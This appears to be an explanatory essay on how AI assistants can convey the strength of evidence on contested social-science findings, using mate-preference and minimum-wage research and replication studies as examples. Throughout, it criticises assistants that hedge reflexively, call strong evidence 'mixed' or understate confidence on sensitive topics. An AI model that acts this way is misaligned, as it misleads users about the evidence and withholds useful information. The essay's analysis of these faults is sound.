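# How language models should convey strength of evidence on contested social science findings

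## What an assistant is asked to do when a finding is contested

A contested finding is a research claim on which informed researchers disagree, whether about the data, the explanation or what follows from it. The social sciences have many, including findings on how minimum wages affect jobs and how social media affects teenagers. People now ask AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models, about such claims. To answer well, an assistant has to report what researchers found and convey the strength of evidence, meaning how well the available studies, taken together, support a stated claim.

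Take an ordinary question: do men and women want different things in a partner? An assistant might reply:

> Yes. Men want youth and beauty, women want money and status. Evolution made us this way, and studies in every culture prove it.

Or it might reply:

> This topic is complex and sensitive. Research findings are mixed, people differ, and it is important not to generalise. You may want to consult a range of perspectives.

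It could also write something longer:

> On average, men and women say they want somewhat different things in a partner. In surveys across dozens of countries, men put more weight on looks and youth, and women put more on money and status. The average differences on looks and money are small to moderate, and both sexes rank kindness high. It is less clear that these preferences predict whom people choose, because in speed-dating studies men and women often respond to looks and prospects about equally. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Evolved tastes and women's weaker earning power could each produce this pattern, and researchers can't distinguish between them using surveys alone.

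Overclaiming means stating a finding more strongly, more generally or more causally than the evidence allows, and the reply about evolution does all three. "Men want youth and beauty" is a generic statement, a generalization that doesn't specify how many men, where or by how much. The reply also says "every culture", though no one has sampled every culture. "Evolution made us this way" makes a causal claim from a pattern in questionnaire answers.

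The reply about complexity hedges reflexively, because its qualifications come from the topic and not from any limitation in the evidence. A quick way to detect this is to move the text to another question, since the same sentences would fit just as well under one about minimum wages. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Ordinary caution identifies a limitation in the evidence and helps readers see where a conclusion holds, while a defensive qualification identifies no limitation and only protects the claim from criticism. The long reply above also expresses many doubts, but each applies to a particular claim and comes with a reason.

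Hedging can misrepresent the evidence too. An assistant that calls the literature "mixed" when surveys in dozens of countries agree is making a false claim. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), written for grading medical answers, scores expressed uncertainty on a five-point scale. False certainty earns a 1, and a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" earns only a 2. An answer reaches 4 only if its confidence is in proportion to the evidence, and 5 only if it also explains where the important uncertainty comes from.

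Tone matters more for an assistant than for a single human expert. When a lecturer overstates a finding, colleagues may object and students may have read something else. Someone who asks an assistant usually reads one reply, and many people will not check it. The same system also gives much the same reply to very many other people, so a slant in its wording does not average out. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, observes that people use models as an alternative to reading the source, and that the original researchers' caveats may be lost. Thelwall suggests the term "weak hallucination" for cases where the model states no false fact but misrepresents the strength of the evidence.

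### What the studies measure

Behind a phrase like "a small to moderate amount" stands an *effect size*, a measure of how large a difference or association is. For a difference between two groups, researchers often use Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from their own group's average. If men in some country average 178 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm in each sex, then d is 13 ÷ 7, or about 1.9. That is very large for psychology, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Poldrack (2020), also using height, points out that even groups this far apart overlap, and some members of each are more like the other group. Groups overlap far more at the effect sizes usual in psychology. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Methods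 Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences* gives the overlap as 69% for a large effect and 92% for a small one. For associations, such as that between income and number of dates, the usual measure is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

A difference in a sample may be due to chance in who took part. To judge this, researchers calculate a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed and the study's other assumptions held. A result with p below 0.05 is conventionally called *statistically significant*. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out the American Statistical Association's warnings about this term, which misleads people. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. It also doesn't measure the size or importance of a difference, because with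 enough participants even a trivial difference produces a tiny p-value. A value near 0.05, taken alone, is only weak evidence against the assumption of no difference. A reader told only that "studies find a significant difference" therefore doesn't know how large the difference is or how strong the evidence for it is.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. If the true difference between men and women on some preference is d = 0.5, a study of 20 men and 20 women has about a one in three chance of detecting it, while a study with 64 of each has an 80% chance. A null result from the smaller study is therefore only weak evidence that no difference exists. Any significant result from it would exaggerate the true effect, because with 20 people per group the observed difference must reach about d = 0.64 to be significant.

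Journals publish positive results more often than null ones, a tendency called *publication bias*. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues examined 200 papers and estimated that 2,747 of the 3,066 claims in them, or 89.6%, were statistically significant. Researchers are unlikely to guess right that often, with studies powerful enough to show it nearly every time. More plausibly, null results went unpublished, or researchers reworked their analyses until they got a significant result.

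A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of many studies of one question, typically as an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the medical-review organisation Cochrane, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues list better precision and a chance to settle controversies among its benefits, but warn that it can mislead seriously. For instance, if ten published studies with 20 people a side each had to show an effect of at least 0.64 in the expected direction to get into print, as in the example above, the combined estimate will also be at least 0.64, and it will look precise but be wrong.

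Researchers can also recheck a finding, but people use the same words for different kinds of checks. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) proposes fixed meanings. A published survey of what people want in a partner has *reproducibility* if someone runs the original analysis on the original data and gets the published numbers. It has *robustness* if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar answer, say after leaving out married respondents. *Replication* means testing the same question with new data, for instance by surveying different people. The Center stresses that a successful reproduction does not by itself imply a successful replication. If researchers only reran the code and an assistant writes "other researchers confirmed the finding", each word is defensible but the assistant is overclaiming.

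### Calibration, and why it is not enough

*Calibration* is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its claims turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated assistant calls 100 independent claims 80% likely, about 80 should hold, though chance could easily put the count anywhere from 72 to 88. A count of 60 would mean the assistant overclaims, and a count of 97 would mean it is too cautious. The same count reveals both errors, which is a good reason to treat them as one kind of error.

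An assistant can also be well calibrated without knowing which claims are true. Suppose half of 100 claims are true and an assistant says "50%" to each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help users tell the true claims from the false ones. Suppose another assistant says 80% for 50 of the claims, of which 40 are true, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its users can tell which claims are more likely to be true. This ability to give well-supported claims higher confidence than poorly supported ones is called *discrimination*. It improves the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and the first assistant scores 0.25 while the second scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

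*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the less useful forecast appears better calibrated. One of a hundred cardinals will be elected pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful, but its calibration looks worse because 20% of the front-runners won, not 10%. Over many conclaves, the better-informed forecaster might prove well calibrated too. Anyone testing an assistant on a small set of claims faces the same difficulty.

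Saying "the evidence is mixed" about every social science finding is like giving every finding a 50% probability. An assistant that did this might even look calibrated, since about half of the findings that Tyner and colleagues retested replicated, but its readers wouldn't learn which findings were more likely to replicate.

A model can also be fairly good at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones and still state the wrong probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models real experimental results from biology and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, leading models that newer versions have since overtaken, ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than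 those from answering 50% every time, largely because the probabilities they gave were too low. Gene activity is very different from dating preferences, but a model may make a similar mistake with social science findings, distinguishing strong claims from weak ones but wording all of them too cautiously.

### Three things that "probably" can mean

Suppose an assistant writes, "Men probably care more about looks than women do." "Probably" may express recall confidence, meaning that the model learned about such surveys in training but could be misremembering them. It may express the strength of the evidence, meaning that the surveys support the claim well though not beyond doubt. Or a reader may take it as a remark about effect size, that men care somewhat more, or that most men do. A reader who doubts the model's memory should look up the source, but one who doubts the evidence has to wait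 for better studies, since looking up the same ones again won't help. And if the effect is small, the finding would be little help in predicting how much any particular man cares about looks, even if the evidence for it were perfect.

Specialists do not agree on what words like "likely" mean either. In a prompt printed in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model rates its own earlier answer to a multiple-choice question, and "likely" means a 60–70% chance that the answer is correct. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a 66–100% likelihood that a statement about the climate is true, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019). The International Agency for Research on Cancer has a category called "probably carcinogenic", which van der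 Bles and colleagues read more as a summary of the quality of the evidence than as a probability.

That agency's categories also show how badly people can confuse strength of evidence with effect size. Processed meat and cigarettes share the top category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the agency judges the evidence equally convincing for both. The two are not equally carcinogenic, and van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion on this point. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) still has to explain that the categories grade the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure.

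Evidence for a claim can be strong even when the claim is false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, assembled 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them. Before the trial, an assistant could have correctly reported good evidence for one of these practices and still been wrong about the treatment.

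A model's confidence in its recall of a finding is separate from the strength of the evidence and the size of the effect. The difference is clearest when a model is certain that the evidence is weak. Suppose a user pastes in a paper on whether background music makes strangers' photographs more attractive. It reports one experiment on 40 students, with d = 0.9, and nobody has tried to replicate it. The model has the text in front of it, so it can be almost certain that the paper reports a large effect, but the evidence for that effect is very weak. "Music probably makes people more attractive" would overstate the evidence, and "I'm not sure" would leave out what the model can say with confidence. It could write, "One experiment on 40 students reported a large effect. Nobody has repeated it, and significant results from studies this small tend to be exaggerated, so this is weak evidence." This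 reply conveys the weakness of the evidence without using "may" or "might". The opposite can also happen, when a model half-remembers a very large, careful study that found a tiny effect.

Models do not reliably make even the coarser distinction between questions that nobody could answer and questions that they cannot answer themselves. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that lacked a unique objective answer, mixed with answerable questions that were often too hard for them. On questions of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognising that a question had no such answer, but 29.0 at recognising that the limitation was its own. Longer reasoning often lowered performance. On mathematics problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 at recognising its own limits, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.0.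 Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume that a solution exists, so that when it fails it attributes the failure to the question. Newer models have since been released, and maths problems with missing information differ from disputed studies. But a model that makes the same mistake about social science will tell its user that researchers are divided when it has only failed to recall what they found.

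## Working out what the dispute is about

An assistant should work out which claim researchers disagree about before it writes "researchers disagree". A question about a contested finding usually contains several claims, and researchers who agree on one may disagree about another. The assistant should therefore start by splitting the question into five layers. The table does this for whether minimum wages destroy jobs, a question unrelated to sex or gender.

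| Layer | General question | Minimum wages |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Is there a difference or association at all? | Do studies tend to find fewer low-paid jobs after a rise? |
| Size | How large is it? | How many jobs go, compared with the pay that workers gain? |
| Reach | Which people, places and measures does it hold for? | Teenagers or all low-paid workers? A rise to $9 or to $30? |
| Cause | What produces it? | Did the rise cost the jobs, or would they have gone anyway? |
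| What follows | What should anyone do about it? | Is the rise worth having? |

Economists disagree even about how divided they are on whether minimum wages reduce employment. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) collected summaries by economists who had read much the same papers. Some wrote that minimum wages do not reduce employment, some that the evidence is too mixed for any conclusion, and a few that most of it points to job losses. To check these summaries, Neumark and Shirley gathered 70 US studies published since 1992 and asked each study's authors which estimate best captured its conclusion, using their own reading where nobody replied. Of these estimates, 79.2% were negative, meaning that employment fell as the minimum wage rose, and 46.2% were negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. The published estimates are therefore not evenly split, though this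 doesn't prove that minimum wages reduce employment, since journals may have preferred studies that found an effect.

Counting negative estimates leaves out their size. The usual measure is the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in the minimum wage, and it is hard to compare across studies. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, give the example of a figure of −0.05. For teenagers, about 40% of whom earn the minimum, that is a fairly small loss, but for college graduates, few of whom do, it would be a large one. Dube and Zipperer therefore scale the job loss by the pay rise:

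own-wage elasticity = % change in a group's employment ÷ % change in its average wage caused by the policy

Across 72 published studies, the median estimate was −0.13. At that value, a policy that raises restaurant workers' average pay by 10% reduces restaurant jobs by 1.3%, and the workers as a group still get about 87% of the extra pay they would have had without job losses. Dube and Zipperer count anything closer to zero than −0.4 as small, though they accept that others may draw the line elsewhere. Neumark and Dube have long been on opposite sides of this debate, but their summaries are compatible, since most published estimates are negative and most are small.

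The evidence is less uniform on which workers are affected. Neumark and Shirley found stronger evidence of job losses among teenagers, young adults and less-educated workers, and stronger evidence still in studies of workers whom the minimum wage directly affects. In studies of low-wage industries, only 32.3% of estimates were negative and significant. For the 21 published studies of broad groups of low-wage workers, Dube and Zipperer's median estimate was 0.02, which is close to zero. Some groups can still lose jobs when the average effect is near zero. Marginal Revolution's *The New Consensus on the Minimum Wage* (2025) quotes research by Clemens, Gentry and Meer, who found that large minimum wage increases significantly reduce employment among people with severe disabilities.

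Past minimum wage increases may also be a poor guide to much larger ones. When the Kent A. Clark Center, which polls a panel of prominent economists, asked about a $15 federal minimum, Eric Maskin of Harvard doubted that economists could learn much from previous studies about so large an increase. Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* describes a more recent proposal for a minimum as high as $30.

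Economists still disagree about whether raising the minimum wage causes job losses. A prominent 2019 study by Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer compared states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not, from three years before each of 138 increases to five years after. It found almost no effect on employment. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, applied the same design to nearly identical data and found significant job losses. One reason for the difference is that the 2019 study measured jobs per resident. If a state with 1,000,000 jobs and 2,000,000 residents loses 2% of each, jobs per resident do not change, but the state has lost 20,000 jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez counted jobs directly, or divided them by a fixed population. They also included jobs at every wage, while the 2019 study counted only those paying from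 $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it.

The better count depends partly on why the population fell. If the higher minimum wage drove people away, dividing by the current population hides part of its effect. If people were leaving anyway, a simple count of jobs makes the minimum wage appear to have caused losses that it didn't. Both teams use modern methods and get different answers because of choices like this one, so the finding isn't yet robust to other reasonable analyses.

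People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about the facts. In another poll, the Kent A. Clark Center asked 38 economists about raising the federal minimum wage to $9. Of these, 34% agreed that the increase would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 32% disagreed. But 47% agreed that it would be a desirable policy, and 11% disagreed. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* (2019) describes a trade-off in which a higher federal minimum would raise most low-wage workers' earnings but leave some others jobless. Better estimates of both effects would help, but someone would still have to decide how many lost jobs the extra pay is worth.

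With the layers separated, an assistant could answer the original question like this:

> Most published US studies find that raising the minimum wage eliminates some low-paid jobs, though the losses are usually small relative to the pay that workers gain. The evidence is clearer in studies of teenagers than in studies of low-wage industries. Economists still argue over whether the best comparisons show a small loss or none, and past increases are a poor guide to much larger ones. Whether an increase is worth it also depends on how you weigh higher pay for many people against lost jobs for some.

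### Measuring disagreement

An assistant that says experts are divided should have evidence for that claim. A survey can provide some, if the assistant checks how the question was worded. According to Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*, only 26% of the economists polled about a $15 minimum agreed that it would "substantially" lower employment among low-wage workers, and 38% were uncertain. Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented that employment would probably be lower, but that it was not at all clear it would be substantially lower. In a 2021 poll reported by FEE, a free-market advocacy group, 45% agreed that a $15 minimum would lower such employment "in many states". The polls were six years apart and their wording differed in other ways, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to "substantially" alone. Still, it is a mistake to cite the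 26% as the share of economists who expect any job losses, because the question was about substantial ones.

The most detailed survey on socially sensitive findings comes from Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions psychologists considered taboo, and chose ten. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 leading US universities to rate each conclusion from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true), and 470 took part. The professors also rated how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs openly in a professional setting, such as a conference.

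| Conclusion, shortened | Average confidence that it is true | Standard deviation | Average reluctance to share beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 32 | 43 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 28 | 34 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 32 | 42 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 29 | 47 |
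| Men's sexual coercion likely evolved because it gave some advantage | 53 | 26 | 50 |
| US social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 30 | 35 |
| Racial bias is not the main driver of higher crime rates among Black Americans | 47 | 30 | 44 |
| Gender bias is not the main driver of women's under-representation in science and engineering | 45 | 28 | 38 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in IQ scores | 29 | 29 | 40 |
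| Workplace diversity often leads to worse performance | 21 | 24 | 26 |

Every conclusion drew at least one 0 and at least one 100, and Clark and colleagues saw little or no consensus on any of them. The extremes are weak evidence for that, because one person among more than 400 is enough to produce each. The standard deviations are better evidence. Answers spread evenly along the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 29, and most of these conclusions are close to that, so the professors did differ a great deal. The last conclusion is an exception. Its average was 21 and its spread was smaller, so most of the professors evidently doubted it, and it would be misleading to call psychologists "divided" on it.

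The survey can't show exactly what the professors disagreed about. The statement "Men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution" combines a pattern with a cause, and doesn't specify how large the differences are or how widely they hold. A professor who answered 50 may be sure that the differences exist but unsure what causes them, or may doubt that there is much difference to explain. An assistant would therefore be guessing if it cited this item as evidence that psychologists disagree about whether men and women differ. Research on mating preferences, which a later section covers, allows these questions to be judged separately.

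Only about one in ten of the invited professors took part. They resembled the wider group in age, gender, rank and politics, but professors who answer a survey about taboos may still hold different views from those who ignore it. The survey invited psychology faculty in general, so a memory specialist could rate claims about crime or workplace performance, and that rating counted as much as anyone's. It also matters who runs a survey. The poll behind Fox News's article on the $30 proposal, which found economists sceptical of steep increases, came from the Employment Policies Institute, a group that argues against such increases.

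Reputational pressure affects what experts say in public, and perhaps what they tell a survey. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the conclusion true were more reluctant to share their beliefs, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the conclusion that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who doubted it were more reluctant (r = −0.56). Tenure made no difference. Clark and colleagues relied on professors' reports of how they would feel and did not observe anyone staying silent. But if the reports are accurate, someone who judges expert opinion from conferences or social media will underestimate how many psychologists hold the less acceptable view.

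Even a perfect survey would show only what experts believe. Equitable Growth reports that 90% of economists in one late-1940s poll agreed that raising the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers. It attributes a later shift in opinion largely to new research by David Card and Alan Krueger. An assistant can use a survey to check the sentence "experts disagree", but it has to read the studies to find out how strong the evidence is.

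### Bias in research on sex and gender

Some people distrust research on sex differences because they think the field's politics suppress unwelcome results. Clark and colleagues' survey partly supports this view. Of the professors who stated their politics, 92.6% placed themselves at or left of the midpoint, and more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten conclusions in the survey. But professors had little desire to discourage research, averaging 9 out of 100 for research on evolved sex differences.

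Others distrust the same research because they think traditional assumptions about women have distorted it. In *New 'ethics guidance' for top science journals*, Fine (2022) describes Edward Clarke, a nineteenth-century Harvard professor who claimed that higher education would damage women's fertility by diverting energy to the brain. Fine objects to this claim because it was bad science; if it had been true, women would have wanted to know. On the account Fine prefers, research is sexist when assumptions about gender lead scientists to misread data or ignore other explanations, whatever conclusion they reach.

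In the survey, male professors' confidence in evolved psychological sex differences averaged 75 and female professors' averaged 53, a large gap (d = 0.88). This suggests that something besides the published evidence shapes professors' beliefs, but it doesn't show whose beliefs are distorted. The women may be too sceptical, or the men too easily convinced. The two groups may also work in different subfields and know different studies.

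An assistant shouldn't lower its confidence in a finding merely because researchers in the field lean one way or because the conclusion suits a prejudice. That would be reflexive hedging, since the same doubt would apply equally to every study on the subject. Bias becomes a limitation of the evidence when someone can point to its effect on the research, such as a measure left out or a rival explanation never tested. The assistant should look for these faults just as hard when the result fits its own leanings.

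### Do sensitive findings need stronger evidence?

In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published an editorial on research that might harm the groups it describes. Its chief editor, Stavroula Kousta, wrote in a post quoted by Quillette (2022) that ethical principles of benefit and harm should apply to all research about humans, not just research with human participants. Under the publisher's *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, authors should define and justify the groups they compare, explain how they dealt with confounding factors such as income, and put their findings in context. Editors may refuse or retract work if a substantial risk of harm outweighs the benefits, or if its content "could reasonably be perceived to undermine" a group's rights and dignities.

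City Journal's *And Yet It Moves* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed". Fine accepts that publishing research can harm people indirectly, but expects that editors will judge harm through their own assumptions and that groups with something to lose will present unwelcome findings as harmful. Most of the psychologists surveyed by Clark and colleagues would probably side with the critics. On a scale from 0 (never legitimate) to 100 (always legitimate), they rated retraction over possible harm to vulnerable groups 30 on average, and retraction for fraud 99. Why Evolution Is True's *Nature Human Behavior is back, this time touting “allyship”* (2025), a critical blog post, says that Kousta later retreated slightly from the statement.

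Definitions, confounders and context help readers judge a finding, and an assistant should supply them too. But if editors used their power to refuse papers mostly against one kind of result, the published literature would become lopsided, as it does when null results go unpublished, and an assistant that summarised it faithfully would repeat the distortion.

Some philosophers have argued that values affect how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim. This is the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand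 more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, scientists make value judgements as part of their job, and a finding that could harm many people if wrong needs stronger support.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decision to accept them to whoever has to act. He argued that a scientist couldn't choose the right threshold for acceptance anyway, because people will use the same finding for different purposes, with different consequences if it is wrong.

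A little arithmetic shows why this matters for an assistant. Suppose that acting on a false claim costs A, and failing to act on a true one costs B. If the claim has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and not acting has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is therefore better when

p > A ÷ (A + B)

If acting on a false finding is as bad as failing to act on a true one, a person should act when the finding is more than 50% likely to be true. If acting on a false finding is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. An assistant that reports 80% serves people with either threshold, since the first will act and the second will wait. If it lowers that to 60% because the topic is sensitive, someone with a threshold of 70% will fail to act when they should have, and the person with the 90% threshold gains nothing because they would have waited anyway. Anyone whose threshold already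 allows for the stakes will end up counting them twice.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person can be 80% confident without accepting any further claim. That answer works better for a private state of mind than for a published estimate, because someone producing an estimate must decide which studies to count and when to stop looking for more.

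Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* opposes keeping values out of scientific reasoning. Her earlier paper, from 2000, extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make before they calculate any probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, for example, pathologists had to decide whether borderline liver slides showed tumours. If they counted too many, regulators might restrict a safe chemical, and if they counted too few, people might be exposed to a dangerous one. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate. An adviser who can use only a fixed set of words has to choose which way to err when an estimate falls on the border between two of them.

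In a 2013 defence of value-free science, Gregor Betz replied that scientists can avoid much of this problem by hedging. They can report a range, or say what a result depends on, until the statement is so well supported that nobody needs to consider how harmful an error would be. For example, Rudner's challenge applies to "Minimum wages reduce employment", but may not apply to "If employment would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the comparison states, the increase eliminated between 0% and 3% of these jobs". Betz's solution is incomplete, because a wide enough range is safe but useless, and someone has to decide how much precision to give up. But it suits an assistant, which has room to explain and can give more detail if the user asks.

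*Moral encroachment* is a more direct challenge. On this view, a person can need more evidence to justify a belief when being mistaken would be morally worse. Rima Basu has argued that a belief about someone can wrong them even when statistics support it. In a standard example, a guest at a club assumes that a Black man in the lobby is on the staff because most of the Black people there are. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger applies this higher standard to *accepting* such a conclusion, or treating it as settled, so a person who doesn't accept it can still judge it probable.

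These arguments mostly concern conclusions about individuals. They are a good reason for an assistant not to tell a user what a particular woman wants in a partner based on a survey average, but a much weaker reason for it to understate its confidence in the average itself.

### What the stakes should change

Suppose an assistant sees test scores for two groups, labelled only A and B, and estimates an 80% chance that the difference between them would appear again in new data. It then learns that the groups are men and women. The estimate should change if the labels make other evidence relevant, such as earlier studies that found no difference, but not merely because the topic is sensitive, since that doesn't make the difference less likely to reappear. An assistant that routinely lowered such estimates to 60% because a topic was sensitive would be poorly calibrated.

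The cautious answer is also not always obvious, because expressing less confidence in a finding protects people from one mistake but exposes them to the opposite one. For example, the finding about minimum wages and severely disabled workers concerns a vulnerable group, but an assistant that played it down for that reason could hide a harm from the people who suffer it.

Rudner is right that stakes should affect how hard the assistant checks a claim. Before it repeats a claim that could damage people's reputations or livelihoods, it should open the source if it can, and look for failed replications and rival explanations. It may then legitimately change its confidence because it has more evidence. But it has to check welcome and unwelcome claims equally hard. If it looks for flaws only in unwelcome findings, its picture of the literature will be skewed even if each correction is accurate.

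The stakes also affect what else the answer should include. A user who asks whether men outperform women on some test may need only a sentence about the average. If the user is deciding whom to hire, the assistant should also mention how much the groups overlap, any dispute about the cause, and how very little the user can infer about any one applicant from the average. If the user insists on a bare yes or no, the assistant has to choose a threshold, and it can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. Usually it can add "probably" and a reason, so the user can choose their own threshold.

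## Setting the starting odds from replication research

After working out which claim is in dispute, an assistant needs a rough idea of how likely such claims are to hold up. Nobody has repeated the experiment on background music from the earlier example, but researchers have repeated hundreds of other published social science studies, and roughly half of the repeats found a significant effect in the same direction. That proportion is a *base rate*, meaning how often something happens across a group of cases. The assistant can use it as a starting probability, then raise or lower it.

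The Open Science Collaboration, a large team of psychologists, published the first well-known base rate for replication in 2015. It repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, and 36% of the repeats gave a significant result in the original direction. The Many Labs projects tested fewer findings, each at dozens of sites. Many Labs 2, published in 2018, replicated about half of its 28 findings, and the rest mostly failed everywhere they were tested. The rate was somewhat higher, about 60%, in repeats of 18 economics experiments and of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

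### The SCORE replications

The best base rate now comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In SCORE's replication study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The papers dated from 2009 to 2018 and covered psychology, economics, political science, sociology, education and business.

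The usual test of replication is a significant result in the same direction, and 55.1% of the claims passed it. Some papers supplied many claims, though, and the rate is 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%) when every paper counts equally. This per-paper rate is the better starting point when a user asks about a single paper. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on 13 papers and the differences between fields were not significant. An assistant therefore has no good reason to trust an education paper more than an economics paper based on these rates.

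Effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the teams repeated only positive results, and some results come out positive partly by luck. But a reader who hears only that "half of findings replicate" may wrongly assume that the effects in the half that replicated are as large as first reported.

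Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen tests of replication success, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the test. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect size lies within the replication's confidence interval. A real effect can easily fail that test if the original study exaggerated its size. The highest rate comes from combining the original and new results and checking whether the combined result is significant. That test counts the original result as evidence for itself, so 74.8% is too high as a starting probability.

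In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance would produce this about 2.5% of the time if there were no effect, and even less often if the original effect were real. So in some cases the two studies must have differed in a way that mattered, or one of them contained an error. Tyner and colleagues describe how hard it can be to decide what counts as the same study. If a 2009 experiment on American voters used President Obama as an example, the right choice for a team repeating it years later could be to keep Obama, use the current president, or use the leader of the participants' country, depending on why Obama was in the experiment.

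Even a successful replication supports only part of what a paper typically claims. Of the five layers in the previous section, it mainly tests the pattern. Repeating a misleading survey question will produce misleading answers again, and two studies with the same design can be wrong about the cause for the same reason.

### Rechecking the original data

SCORE also tested reproducibility by rerunning the original analyses on the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and got it from the original researchers for only 24.0%. They could rebuild some other datasets from public sources such as censuses. Of the 143 papers they assessed, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original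 p-values. At least approximate reproduction was achieved for 91% of papers whose data and code had both been shared, but for only 38% of those whose dataset the team had to reconstruct. Many failures may therefore reflect poor record-keeping rather than false findings.

Robustness was a harder test because analysts could make their own choices. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the data to at least five independent analysts. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size, measured as Cohen's d, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions varied less than effect sizes. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. (*Automated reproducibility assessments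 in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that language models doing this kind of work reached the original conclusion in 80% of studies.) The dispute among minimum-wage researchers over whether to count jobs or jobs per resident is therefore a common kind of problem.

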